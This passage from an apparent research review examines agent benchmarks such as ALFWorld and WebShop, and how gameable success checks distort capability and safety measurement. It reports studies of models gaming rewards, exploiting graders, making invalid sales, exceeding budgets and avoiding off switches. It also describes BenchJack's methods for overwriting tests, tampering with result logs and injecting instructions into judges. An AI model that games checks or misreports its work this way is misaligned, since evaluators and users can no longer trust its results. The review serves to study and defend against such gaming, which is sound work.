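| Prompt format | ALFWorld success (%) | WebShop success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts between actions (ReAct) | 75.4 | 30.0 |
| No thoughts | 73.1 | 37.0 |
| One plan at the start | 73.1 | 31.0 |
| A reflection on the goal at every step | 82.1 | 24.0 |

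The prompt format with the highest ALFWorld score has the lowest WebShop score. Chance could account for some of these differences, since the scores come from 134 ALFWorld games and 100 WebShop instructions, but a prompt chosen for one benchmark may not suit the other.

Trained agents also differ in their starting points. Before reinforcement learning, Yu and colleagues trained their 1.5B model to imitate successful episodes by GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model. This stage alone brought it to about 66% on ALFWorld's seen games. Xu and colleagues list 4.1% for the same model with no training on the task. Comparing the final scores of methods that start this far apart doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

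Many researchers also add partial rewards, because ALFWorld's success check gives no credit for progress. Huo and colleagues count the game's reply "Nothing happens" against an action, and replies such as "You open" or "You pick up" in its favour. During training, they multiply the step's original return by a weight based on these replies. With the settings that scored best in their tests, a favourable reply gives a weight of 1.6, unless an upper limit reduces it.

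Because the weight multiplies the final reward, an agent that keeps opening drawers but never completes the task gains nothing from it. In a successful episode, however, opening a useless drawer receives the same extra weight as opening the right one. The average weight rose to between 1.4 and 1.5 during training. Huo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the agent was taking more useful actions, but it could also mean that the agent was opening more things. Counting unnecessary openings in each episode would help distinguish the two.

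SCPO, a method from Xu and colleagues, gives a failed attempt credit for steps that resemble those of a successful attempt at the same task. It credits each step of the successful attempt only once, so an agent can't collect the same credit again by repeating itself. When they removed this restriction, ALFWorld success fell from 93.7% to 90.1%, but training runs varied enough that chance could explain the drop.

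These rewards affect only training. The reported success rate comes from the usual success check, so collecting partial credit in the final test does not raise it.

### From text to the simulator

The largest change of set-up is between ALFWorld's text games and its three-dimensional simulator. When BUTLER, the agent in the original study, moved from the text games to the simulator, its success rate fell by about half in familiar rooms and by more than two thirds in new ones. A modern agent might not lose the same share, but a score of 97% on the text games is no evidence that it would avoid a drop.

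The table compares results from both versions. All the 2026 results are for text games. The limit is 50 steps, except that Chen and colleagues do not state one in their main descriptions.

| Paper | Agent and preparation | Games | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shridhar and colleagues, 2020 | BUTLER, text | Unseen | 35 |
| Shridhar and colleagues, 2020 | BUTLER, simulator | Unseen | 10 |
| Xu and colleagues, June 2026 | GPT-4o, no task training | Seen | 48.0 |
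| Xu and colleagues, June 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no task training | Seen | 60.3 |
| Xu and colleagues, June 2026 | Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GiGPO (quoted result) | Seen | 90.8 |
| Xu and colleagues, June 2026 | Qwen2.5-7B, trained with SCPO | Seen | 95.3 |
| Zhu and colleagues, June 2026 | GPT-4.1-mini, worked examples | Unseen | 75.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues, June 2026 | GPT-4.1-mini, worked examples and notes | Unseen | 96.3 |
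| Chen and colleagues, October 2026 | Qwen3-4B, trained by imitation of a larger model | Unseen | 55.2 |
| Yu and colleagues, October 2026 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, imitation and reinforcement learning | Unseen | 96.6 |

### Why small trained models beat larger general ones

A 7B model trained with GiGPO scores about 91% on ALFWorld, compared with 48.0% for GPT-4o and 60.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On WebShop it scores 72.8%, compared with 23.7% for GPT-4o and 35.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The small model was trained in the same environment it was tested in, with the same commands and kinds of task, and the general models were not, so its higher scores don't show that it is the better general agent.

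Among the general models, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 92.8% of simple pick-and-place tasks but only 26.6% of those that also require cooling the object, and GPT-4o solved 75.3% and 21.6%. Both models could usually find an object and put it somewhere. They may have failed the cooling tasks because they lacked information about ALFWorld's commands. Cooling a mug requires an explicit command to cool it with the fridge, and putting it inside is not enough.

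An experiment by Zhu and colleagues supports this explanation. They kept GPT-4.1-mini's weights fixed and gave it short notes based on earlier episodes. One note explained that a sink can clean an object without the agent turning on a tap. Others listed the usual order of steps for a type of task. ALFWorld success rose from 75.4% to 96.3% with the notes, and reached 97.0% with only those on the order of steps. A general model can therefore make up most of the deficit by reading a few instructions about the environment.

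Notes helped less on WebShop, where success rose from 30% to 42%. In half of the failures in a late round, the agent bought roughly the right product with some details wrong. An agent can know how the site works and still not know which of two similar listings has the requested quality.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro also poorly represent current models. The much newer GPT-5.6-Sol scored 94.7% on ALFWorld in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, which is close to the scores of the best small models. Xu and colleagues, Huo and colleagues, and Du and colleagues all report the same scores for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their tables are not three separate measurements.

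Researchers now also use strong general models to produce training data for smaller ones. For *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models*, Deshpande (2026) collected episodes from GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and nine other models in environments including WebShop. A small model trained on such episodes gets part of its score from the larger models.

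### How much of a difference is chance

Even with identical set-ups, small test sets leave a lot of room for chance. One unseen ALFWorld game is worth 100 ÷ 134, or about 0.75 points. If an agent solves a share p of n games, the usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For an agent that solves 90% of the 134 unseen games, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 134), or about 5 percentage points either way. The table gives the margin for other test sets, assuming one attempt at each task.

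| Test set | Value of one task | Margin at 50% success | Margin at 80% | Margin at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 WebShop instructions | 1.0 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| 128 WebShop instructions | 0.8 | 8.7 | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| 134 unseen ALFWorld games | 0.7 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 140 seen ALFWorld games | 0.7 | 8.3 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| 500 WebShop instructions | 0.2 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

This margin covers chance variation in both which tasks are in the test set and how the agent acts on each run. Repeating the test reduces only the second. Zhu and colleagues ran the same GPT-4.1-mini baseline six times on the same 134 games, and its score ranged from 74.6% to 79.1%, a difference of six games. Yu and colleagues ran six episodes for each of 500 WebShop instructions. Their interval, which accounts for the repeated instructions, runs from 78.0% to 84.1%, or about 3 points either way. Treating all 3,000 episodes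 as independent would give a margin of about 1.4 points.

Training adds another source of chance, because two runs of the same method produce different agents. To compare SCPO with GiGPO, Xu and colleagues kept GiGPO's published configuration and changed only the reward for individual steps. They trained three agents per setting and reported the standard deviation. The last column below gives a rough 95% margin for the gain, calculated from those deviations and assuming that the quoted GiGPO results also come from three runs.

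| Model and benchmark | GiGPO (%) | SCPO (%) | Gain | Margin for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 86.7 | 93.7 | 7.0 | 9 |
| 1.5B, WebShop | 65.0 | 74.8 | 9.8 | 7 |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 90.8 | 95.3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 7B, WebShop | 72.8 | 77.5 | 4.7 | 7 |

Two of the four gains are larger than their margins. Xu and colleagues describe both gains at 1.5B as large relative to the variation between runs, but with only three runs, the ALFWorld gain is uncertain. All four differences favor SCPO, which makes it more likely that SCPO helps at least a little. The margins don't account for variation in the choice of test tasks, so they understate the uncertainty about how the methods would compare on new tasks.

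The choice of baseline could matter more than any of this. Xu and colleagues took GiGPO's scores from the paper that introduced it. Huo and colleagues took theirs from a later paper, which lists 94.3% on ALFWorld and 78.4% on WebShop for GiGPO with the same 7B model. Compared with those figures, SCPO would score only one point higher on ALFWorld and almost one point lower on WebShop. The later scores may come from a more generous set-up, so this comparison isn't reliable either.

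Copying scores can also introduce errors. In the table by Huo and colleagues, every score for the HGPO method is the same for the 1.5B and 7B models, which is very unlikely to be a real result. Xu and colleagues quote 95.4% on ALFWorld and 78.5% on WebShop for HGPO at 7B. Using those scores would shrink the advantage Huo and colleagues report over HGPO at 7B from 4.0 points to 0.6 on ALFWorld, and from 7.4 to 0.4 on WebShop.

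Other published differences amount to a few tasks. Chen and colleagues report that their student model scored 33.6% on WebShop and its larger teacher scored 31.3%. The difference is three instructions, 43 against 40, with one attempt at each.

Selecting the best result from several rounds also inflates a score. Zhu and colleagues tested their WebShop agent after each of ten rounds of note-taking and highlighted the highest success rate, 42% from the last round, which is 12 points above the 30% baseline. The average over the last five rounds, 37%, gives a steadier estimate of the improvement, 7 points.

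Comparing two agents task by task tells us more than comparing their overall percentages, because easy and hard tasks affect both agents alike. Yu and colleagues did this when they removed one part of their training method. WebShop success fell from 81.1% to 75.9%, with a 95% interval for the drop of 2.5 to 7.8 points. This is good evidence that the two agents differ, but weaker evidence about the training methods, because each agent came from a single training run.

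## What gameable environments do to safety measurement

Developers also use agent benchmarks to judge whether an agent is safe, and gameable environments can distort that judgement in three ways. A success score can hide harm the agent caused while completing the task. An agent can look safe only because it is too weak or too passive to do anything dangerous. And training on a gameable reward may teach habits that carry over to other tasks. Most of the evidence comes from other environments, because direct safety tests on ALFWorld and WebShop are scarce.

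### Harm that a success score leaves out

WebShop's success rate and task score don't measure how often an agent buys something it shouldn't. Two agents could each find the right product for 80 of 100 requests, giving both a success rate of 80%. On the other 20, a cautious agent might buy nothing, while a hasty one buys flawed products that each earn a reward of 0.6. The hasty agent would get the higher task score, 92 against 80, even though it spent the user's money on 20 products that may have to be returned.

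Liu and colleagues used logs of old episodes to estimate agents' value, and those logs contain a real case of this kind. An agent opened a men's shirt that wasn't available in the requested colour or size, bought it and earned a reward of 0.727. In another episode, the agent wrote that a makeup palette did not match the request, then bought it and earned the full reward. Either the agent was wrong about the palette or the reward was wrong, but the episode counts as a success in both cases.

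WebShop at least doesn't count purchases over the price limit as successes. Agents on other tasks often exceed such limits. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate software through its screens, and some of its tasks include a harmless constraint such as a budget. Even when the user stated the budget, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash exceeded it in 61.0% of runs in one reasoning setting and 38.5% in the other. In most of these runs, the agent's final message mentioned the limit and reported the booking anyway. The agent was open about this and may have interpreted the budget as negotiable, but the user still had to pay.

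This kind of harm is common among otherwise correct results. *ShellBench* (2026) gives agents everyday tasks in folders full of realistic files and grades correctness and safety separately. Of 40,871 attempts that met every correctness criterion, 4,560 (11%) failed a safety criterion. A benchmark that graded only the finished work would have passed them all. The totals don't separate failures caused by the model from those caused by the software around it.

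More capable agents are not necessarily safer. In *LiveClawBench* (2026), a test of assistants with access to several services, the most capable model scored 51.3 on the safety tasks, compared with 59.5 for the safest model. In unsafe runs, the agent often did more than the user had asked, such as gathering private information and passing it from one service to another.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added to WebShop two forbidden tools that make shopping easier. Agents trained only for task success used them about once per episode. Untrained models used them at least as often, so this training neither created the behaviour nor removed it.

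For ALFWorld, the closest evidence concerns its parent benchmark, ALFRED. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) added six kinds of hazard to 30 simulated kitchens, including fire risks, spoiling food and misused appliances. In one example, an agent has to wash a butter knife but should first take a phone out of the sink. ALFWorld's success check would accept a clean knife in the right drawer whatever happened to the phone. The text games would need new rules to support such a test, because they don't track damage to a phone.

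Torres-Fonseca and colleagues had each of 11 models identify hazards as an outside judge and, in a separate test, choose the next action as the agent in the kitchen. The table shows average results for five models that received a text description of the scene along with the image.

| Model | Identified the hazard (%) | Chose the corrective action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5 | 60.1 |
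| Gemini 1.5-ER | 77.9 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60.8 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 57.2 | 19.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.0 | 7.0 |

Qwen3-VL-32B chose the expected action 80.7% of the time when there was no hazard, so a general inability to plan can't explain its 19.7% with a hazard present. Most wrong answers were steps towards the household goal.

Some of the gap may come from the scoring. The models predicted single steps of recorded runs, and a prediction counted as right only if it gave one specific corrective action and labelled its purpose as removing a hazard. A model that dealt with the hazard one step later would have failed. The identification scores may also be too high, because nearly all the models reported hazards in more than half of the safe scenes. Still, a model's answers to safety questions are a poor guide to what it does during a task.

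### Visible reward and hidden safety objectives

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small grid games from 2017, measures this kind of gap directly. Some of the games score each episode twice, with a visible reward that an agent could learn from and a hidden reward that measures what the designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned nine of these environments into text and tested four language models in 100 episodes of each, with a limit of 50 steps.

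Five of the environments separate the two scores. Each cell in the table gives the average visible reward, then the average hidden reward.

| Environment and safety objective | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Qwen3-235B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor: avoid the hazardous short cut even when nobody is watching | 14.8 / 0.4 | 28.1 / 13.4 | 22.5 / 5.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
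| Tomato Watering: water the plants instead of making them look watered | 10.7 / 3.6 | 13.3 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 7.8 / 3.8 |
| Sokoban: avoid moves that cannot be reversed | 37.4 / 28.5 | 41.2 / 34.8 | 42.4 / 34.1 | 32.3 / 22.8 |
| Boat Race: complete laps instead of collecting the same reward repeatedly | −19.0 / −14.0 | 9.4 / 12.7 | −19.9 / −9.1 | 24.1 / 48.4 |
| Safe Interruptibility: do not avoid or disable the off switch | −46.6 / −45.9 | −33.4 / −17.8 | −8.9 / 30.4 | −1.6 / 41.3 |

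In Absent Supervisor, every model's visible reward was well above its hidden reward. The models took the short path whether or not a supervisor was present. This is unsafe by the designers' standard, but it does not show that the models took advantage of being unwatched, because a model doing that would have taken the long path when the supervisor was present.

The prompts also withheld the goal and the scoring rules. Çağatan and Zhao wanted to see how models behave without a list of what counts as safe, and to avoid reminding them of environments they might have read about. But this omission makes it hard to distinguish gaming from a wrong guess about the task. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, closing more than half the gap to the Thinking model, which scored 48.4 without instructions. Ambiguity therefore explains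 much, but not all, of the Instruct model's poor result.

It is also easy to misread the high hidden rewards in Safe Interruptibility as evidence that an agent accepts being shut down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3, roughly the maximum, without knowing there was an off switch. Its reasoning shows that it took the letter marking the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked straight into it. When the game shut it down, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up". The score is accurate for these episodes, but it gives little reason to expect the same behaviour from an agent that understands what an off switch does.

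Çağatan and Zhao then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward in four of the environments. In Boat Race, the 7B and 14B models learned to step back and forth over one rewarded tile. Their visible reward reached about 22, but their hidden reward ended near 0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed proper laps and had a visible reward of 24.1 and a hidden reward of 48.4. A developer who saw only the visible reward could hardly tell these agents apart.

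In Absent Supervisor, training raised the 14B model's hidden reward from −62.5 to about 25 and its visible reward to about 40. The gap between the two scores widened, but the model did not become less safe in absolute terms. The untrained model did badly on both measures, while the trained model was competent and failed mostly in ways that the visible reward did not penalise.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute these failures to a lack of exploration. A language model takes an obvious route to reward from the start, and training reinforces that route before the model has tried the safe one. It did not help to credit individual steps, lengthen the history, or prompt the model to explore. The explanation also fits WebShop's early purchases, because an agent that buys the first plausible product rarely discovers the reward a longer search would have earned.

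### When weakness or inaction looks like safety

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) examines phone-use agents at moments when they could take a safe action or an unsafe one. They often do neither, for example because they misread the screen. Removing the screenshots in 200 test cases made the agents much less capable and cut their rate of unsafe choices by more than two thirds.

| Condition | Safe action (%) | Unsafe action (%) | Neither (%) | Safe share of relevant actions (%) |
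|---|---|---|---|---|
| With screenshots | 51.7 | 13.0 | 35.3 | 80 |
| Without screenshots | 18.9 | 4.1 | 77.0 | 82 |

The safe figures are what remains after subtracting the other two outcomes, and the last column is calculated from the averages across models. When agents took a relevant action, it was safe about as often in both conditions. The blinded agents therefore had a lower rate of unsafe actions almost entirely because they failed to act more often. A developer who looked only at that rate would conclude that blinding an agent makes it safer.

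The same problem would affect a safety test built on ALFWorld. Suppose an untrained agent uses the microwave in 15% of episodes and mishandles it half the time, causing harm in 7.5% of episodes. After training, it uses the microwave in 96% of episodes and mishandles it a quarter of the time, causing harm in 24% of episodes. The rate of harm per episode has more than tripled, although the agent has become more careful. Comparing these rates would correctly show that the trained agent does more damage over the same number of tasks, but it would be misleading about which agent handles a microwave more safely.

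Some benchmarks deliberately count inaction as a pass. *BARC-Bench* (2026) gives agents ordinary requests that would cross a safety boundary if carried out carelessly. An agent passes a task if, in all five attempts, it either completes the task safely or stops to ask the user before doing anything unsafe. This standard is demanding, since an agent with an independent 5% chance of a violation on each attempt would pass only 77% of tasks. But an agent that always stopped to ask would pass every task. *BARC-Bench* allows this because its main purpose is to measure how often agents do harm, and it doesn't count a deferral as completing the task. The score is misleading when quoted as evidence that an assistant is both safe and useful.

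Asking a question is sometimes the best thing an agent can do, such as when it is about to buy something but has no readable task. But a useful question, a refusal and a crash can all earn the same safety score. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, even gives credit for some empty responses. In contrast, some of *ShellBench*'s safety criteria penalize inaction because they require the agent to do something, such as include a warning.

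A safety score needs a measure of usefulness beside it, but many benchmarks don't have one. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classifies 24 of 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour as measuring only safety. Using one safety score as a substitute for another is also risky. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) notes that some benchmarks ask a model to judge records of other agents' behaviour, while others measure what the model does itself. The *SafetyALFRED* results show that scores on these two kinds of test can differ widely.

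Shopping benchmarks can measure safety separately from task success. In *ShoppingComp* (2025), experts put potential hazards into shopping questions, and a set of safety criteria covers whether the model notices the danger and gives a warning or suggests a safer product. WebShop has no equivalent criteria. An agent that bought nothing there would make no unwanted purchases, but its success rate would be zero.

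### Whether learned gaming spreads to other tasks

How much WebShop training rewards buying the wrong product depends on the training setup. *VH-GPO* (2026) uses the partial score only for evaluation and gives a training reward only when the score is exactly 1. An agent trained this way can still earn full reward for a mistaken match like the LED lights, and any other wrong purchase is penalized no more than buying nothing.

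The larger worry is that an agent rewarded for exploiting one flawed test will look for flaws in others. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models exploited flaws in tasks they could also solve honestly. The agents worked with files and programs in an isolated computer environment on four families of tasks: building a data pipeline, investigating logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing damaged records. A program outside the environment checked the answers. Logs of every command showed whether the agent had taken a forbidden route, such as reading information meant for the grader, skipping required steps or altering the evaluation, so an attempt with a correct answer could still count as an exploit.

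The table shows nine of the 13 models. The harder versions had more data, tighter limits and extra checks, but the same opportunities to cheat.

| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Exploit rate (%) | Exploit rate on harder versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
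| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but one had no recorded exploits and the other had an exploit rate of 11.8%. Models with no recorded exploits on the standard tasks could still have them on the harder versions. The increases for the two newest Claude models are too small to be reliable individually, but none of the 13 models had a lower rate on the harder versions.

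The best evidence about training is the comparison between the two DeepSeek models, which share an architecture and their initial training. After that stage, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3's exploit rate was 0.6% (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and R1-Zero's was 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). Thaman calls this an association because the models differ in all their later training, not only in whether it included reinforcement learning.

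The rates for individual task families look less reliable. Each model had 60 scored steps per family, plus at most 35 longer chains of tasks in total. A single exploit should therefore give a rate of at least about 1%, yet the paper lists 0.4% for DeepSeek-V3 on data pipelines. The overall difference between the models is too large to depend on this discrepancy.

Models often described their exploits as ordinary efficiency. Among models that showed their reasoning, 72% of exploit episodes contained an explicit justification, such as the need to submit something valid in the time available. These justifications can help a monitor find exploits, but a monitor that relied on them would miss the other 28%. They also do not show that the models were trying to deceive anyone.

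*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested a wider range of situations in eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, a customer-service agent is supposed to send every customer a link for rating its performance, and the test measures whether it leaves out the link more often for angry customers. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Grok 4 gamed the tasks most often and the Claude models least often, but every frontier model gamed most of the settings at least some of the time.

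In a comparison of four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, the rate of gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. On average, it rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Reasoning training usually relies heavily on mathematics and coding problems, so the larger increase in coding suggests that much of the effect is limited to tasks like those used in training.

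Part of the increase could come from greater ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that before the training, some models were too weak to make progress in the more complicated settings, so they could not game them. Those models looked honest for the same reason that the phone agents without screenshots looked safe. The customer-service measure also counts a negative difference between angry and friendly customers as zero, so random variation can only push the average up. Even an agent that treats all customers alike would tend to get a small positive score.

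Telling models not to use the specific exploit reduced gaming for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already had a low rate. Gaming fell almost to zero in the sales setting, but it fell less in the coding settings, where one of the tests expected a wrong answer. Developers usually won't know which exploits exist when they write such instructions, so the instructions would probably help less in practice.

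Fine-tuning experiments can test more directly whether one kind of gaming leads to another. Thaman's review of earlier work describes two such experiments from 2025. Taylor and colleagues trained models on many low-stakes examples of reward hacking, and the models then exploited new tasks and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated ones. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learned to exploit its coding environments during reinforcement learning could also deceive and sabotage in some tests.

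Another experiment used synthetic tasks that varied in how much harm the exploit required. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 750 tasks in which exploits did only minor harm. On tasks where an exploit required serious harm and evading oversight, the model's rate of successful exploits rose from 28% to 78%. When the training tasks contained no oversight, the rate on these serious-harm tasks still rose from 23% to 50%. GPT-4.1-mini's rate hardly changed in that second test.

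These figures probably overstate what would happen in ordinary training. The prompts explained exactly how the program would calculate the reward, which made the exploits easier to notice, and the training and test tasks had the same format. GPT-4.1 also learned by imitating written answers, while an agent in reinforcement learning has to find an exploit before training can reinforce it. But the experiment shows that a model can learn something broader than the exploits in its training data.

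### What a shortcut in ALFWorld is evidence of

None of these studies trained an agent on ALFWorld or WebShop and then looked for exploits in unrelated tasks. The closest result is the early trial on Amazon and eBay, where a shopping habit learned in WebShop carried over to other shops, which is very different from altering an evaluation.

Taking a shortcut in ALFWorld doesn't show that an agent intends to deceive or is disposed to tamper. An agent that relies on the action list breaks no instruction and hides nothing. Patrol, which has no intentions, can work the same way.

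The models in the exploit studies, by contrast, could see or were told in the task that they were supposed to do something else. Unlike an agent that searches cabinets in a fixed order, a sales agent that records an invalid sale has broken a rule of its job. WebShop falls between these cases, because an agent that buys the wrong shades has failed its user but may have misread the page or learned that options rarely matter. To call this deception, a researcher would need evidence that the agent knew the product was wrong and led the user to believe it was right.

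We also can't infer restraint when an agent never exploits anything in ALFWorld, because the game gives it no access to the success check.

To test whether ALFWorld's shortcuts have wider effects, researchers could train one copy of a model on the ordinary games and another on games with decoy action lists. They could then give both copies tasks like Thaman's that are easy enough for both to solve without exploits. If the copy trained on the ordinary games exploited those tasks more often, and the difference held up over several training runs, that would be evidence that the shortcut teaches something more general than how to find objects in ALFWorld.

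## Finding faulty success checks before agents do

A developer who trains an agent on a faulty benchmark may discover the fault only from the agent's behaviour, perhaps after publishing its score. Several methods can find such faults earlier. Most examine how a benchmark scores its tasks, so they reveal more about WebShop than about ALFWorld.

### Two questions about any benchmark

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist after studying 17 widely used benchmarks and the faults other researchers had reported in them. The checklist starts from two requirements. Task validity requires that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the designers want to measure, and outcome validity requires that the success check passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the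 task.

The checklist breaks each question into points that a person can verify. For task validity, an auditor confirms, for example, that the environment resets fully between tasks, that agents cannot reach the reference answers, and that an automatic solver can complete the tasks. For outcome validity, the points depend on the type of check. If a program compares the final state of the environment with a target state, the auditor checks that the target covers every state a successful agent could produce, that the comparison includes things the agent was supposed to leave alone, and that a trivial change is not enough to pass. A third part covers reporting, including statistical uncertainty and comparisons with baselines.

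Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, which did not include ALFWorld or WebShop. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

One of the clearest failures was in τ-bench, the test of customer-service agents. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks deliberately ask for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent should look up the rules and refuse. But the success check only confirms that the booking data are unchanged, so an agent that returns an empty response passes all of these tasks. Its 38% success rate is higher than the 35% of an agent based on GPT-4o. On another 2% of the airline tasks, the check looks for certain text anywhere in the answer, so an agent can pass by printing the whole database.

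The errors in other benchmarks went in both directions:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming jobs | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench, programs for graphics processors | Tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena, tasks on simulated websites | Text matching ignores extra material, and a language-model judge accepts some empty answers | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
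| OSWorld, tasks on a desktop computer | Changes to real websites broke 13 of 46 browser tasks | 28 points too low on those 46 tasks for one agent |

Zhu and colleagues report relative errors of up to 100%. For example, if an agent's true success rate is 20% but its benchmark score is 40%, the relative error is 100% and the absolute error is 20 percentage points.

They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications that have known security flaws. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and learns about its contents from the delay. The success check searched the database log for the pause command without confirming that the command had run. Agents could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, which inflated the results by 32.5%. In another task, the agent had to make the application contact a forbidden server, but it could pass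 by contacting the server directly. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious because agents passed this task in every trial. They report that using the checklist reduced the total overestimate by 33 percentage points.

### Attacking the scoring program

A person has to work through a checklist again for every new benchmark and every revision. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a tool that automates this work by directing a coding agent to find faults in a benchmark. The agent then has to show that the faults matter by getting a high score without doing the tasks.

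Wang and colleagues first reviewed known cases of reward hacking and sorted the underlying faults into eight classes. The examples in the table come from their audits.

| Class of fault | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent and the scoring program share an environment | In SkillsBench, the agent could replace the testing tools that would later grade it |
| The agent can reach the answers | NetArena's public code repository contained 5,000 questions with their answers |
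| The scoring program runs the agent's text as code | AgentBench did this with answers to its database tasks |
| A language-model judge may obey the agent's answer | WebArena put the answer into the judge's prompt with nothing to separate it from the instructions |
| Text matching is too loose | On some WebArena tasks, an answer listing a thousand numbers passed because one of them was right |
| The scoring rules have gaps | Terminal-Bench passed attempts that produced no test results |
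| The scoring program trusts results the agent could have written | SWE-bench Verified read test results from a log that the agent's code could alter |
| The agent has permissions it doesn't need | AgentBench's database tasks ran with administrator rights and control over other software containers on the host computer |

BenchJack audits a benchmark in three stages. First, it finds where an evaluation starts, which program calculates the score, and where anything the agent controls enters that program. It then searches for the eight classes of fault, with help from ordinary code scanners, and records the location, severity and affected tasks for each fault it finds. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it, and revises it for the tasks where the exploit failed.

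Anyone can get a perfect score by rewriting the scoring program before the test, so BenchJack needs rules for what counts as a fair exploit. The exploit must run the benchmark in the official way, with its default agent software or a minimal substitute. It cannot change the benchmark beforehand, rely on user error, or use information or actions unavailable to a model during the test. The rules also forbid memorised answers and downloading files to cheat.

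The table lists the ten benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited. The third column gives the number of tasks that the first exploit passed. The last column gives the number that a new exploit passed after another coding agent had tried to repair the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Type of task | First exploit | New exploit after one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 500 of 500 | 400 |
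| SWE-bench Pro | Fixing software | 731 of 731 | 171 |
| FrontierSWE | Long software projects | 17 of 17 | 17 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 241 of 241 | 228 |
| OSWorld | Desktop computing | 369 of 369 | 29 |
| WebArena | Simulated websites | 812 of 812 | 52 |
| NetArena | Managing networks | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 |
| MLE-bench | Machine learning | 74 of 75 | 74 |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 79 of 88 | 79 |
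| AgentBench | Mixed | 300 of 903 | 135 |

On nine of the ten benchmarks, the exploit earned a near-perfect score without solving a task. The lowest of these scores was 90%, on SkillsBench, where the remaining tasks failed for technical reasons. The audit did not cover ALFWorld or WebShop under their own names. AgentBench includes versions of both, but the exploit worked only on its database tasks, and Wang and colleagues describe no fault in its household or shopping tasks.

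BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws, most of which affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. This count is weaker evidence than the exploits, because an exploit that runs and scores proves that its flaw is real. A coding agent identified many of the 219 by reading the source code, and some of these may be false alarms.

Some of the exploits also seem to stretch the rules. The MLE-bench exploit downloads the original competition data and reconstructs the hidden answers from it. In WebArena, a script replaced the model and also answered the calls meant for the language-model judge, which a real agent could not do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether current models use these exploits in normal runs, and that models might struggle to construct some of them. The results therefore measure how exploitable the benchmarks are, not how much of any published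 score came from cheating.

### Whether repairs hold

The repairs usually stopped the original exploit, but on six of the ten benchmarks the new exploit still passed more than half as many tasks as the first. In SkillsBench, for instance, the repair deleted suspicious files below a certain size, so the next exploit used larger files. According to Wang and colleagues, the best predictor of a lasting repair is whether the agent and the program that produces the results run separately. If they share an environment and the agent has full control of it, the agent can usually find another file to replace.

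Wang and colleagues then repeated the cycle of attack and repair for three rounds on the four benchmarks with the best separation: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. The share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. They describe this as a fall from nearly 100%, which is accurate except for AgentBench, where the share started at 33%.
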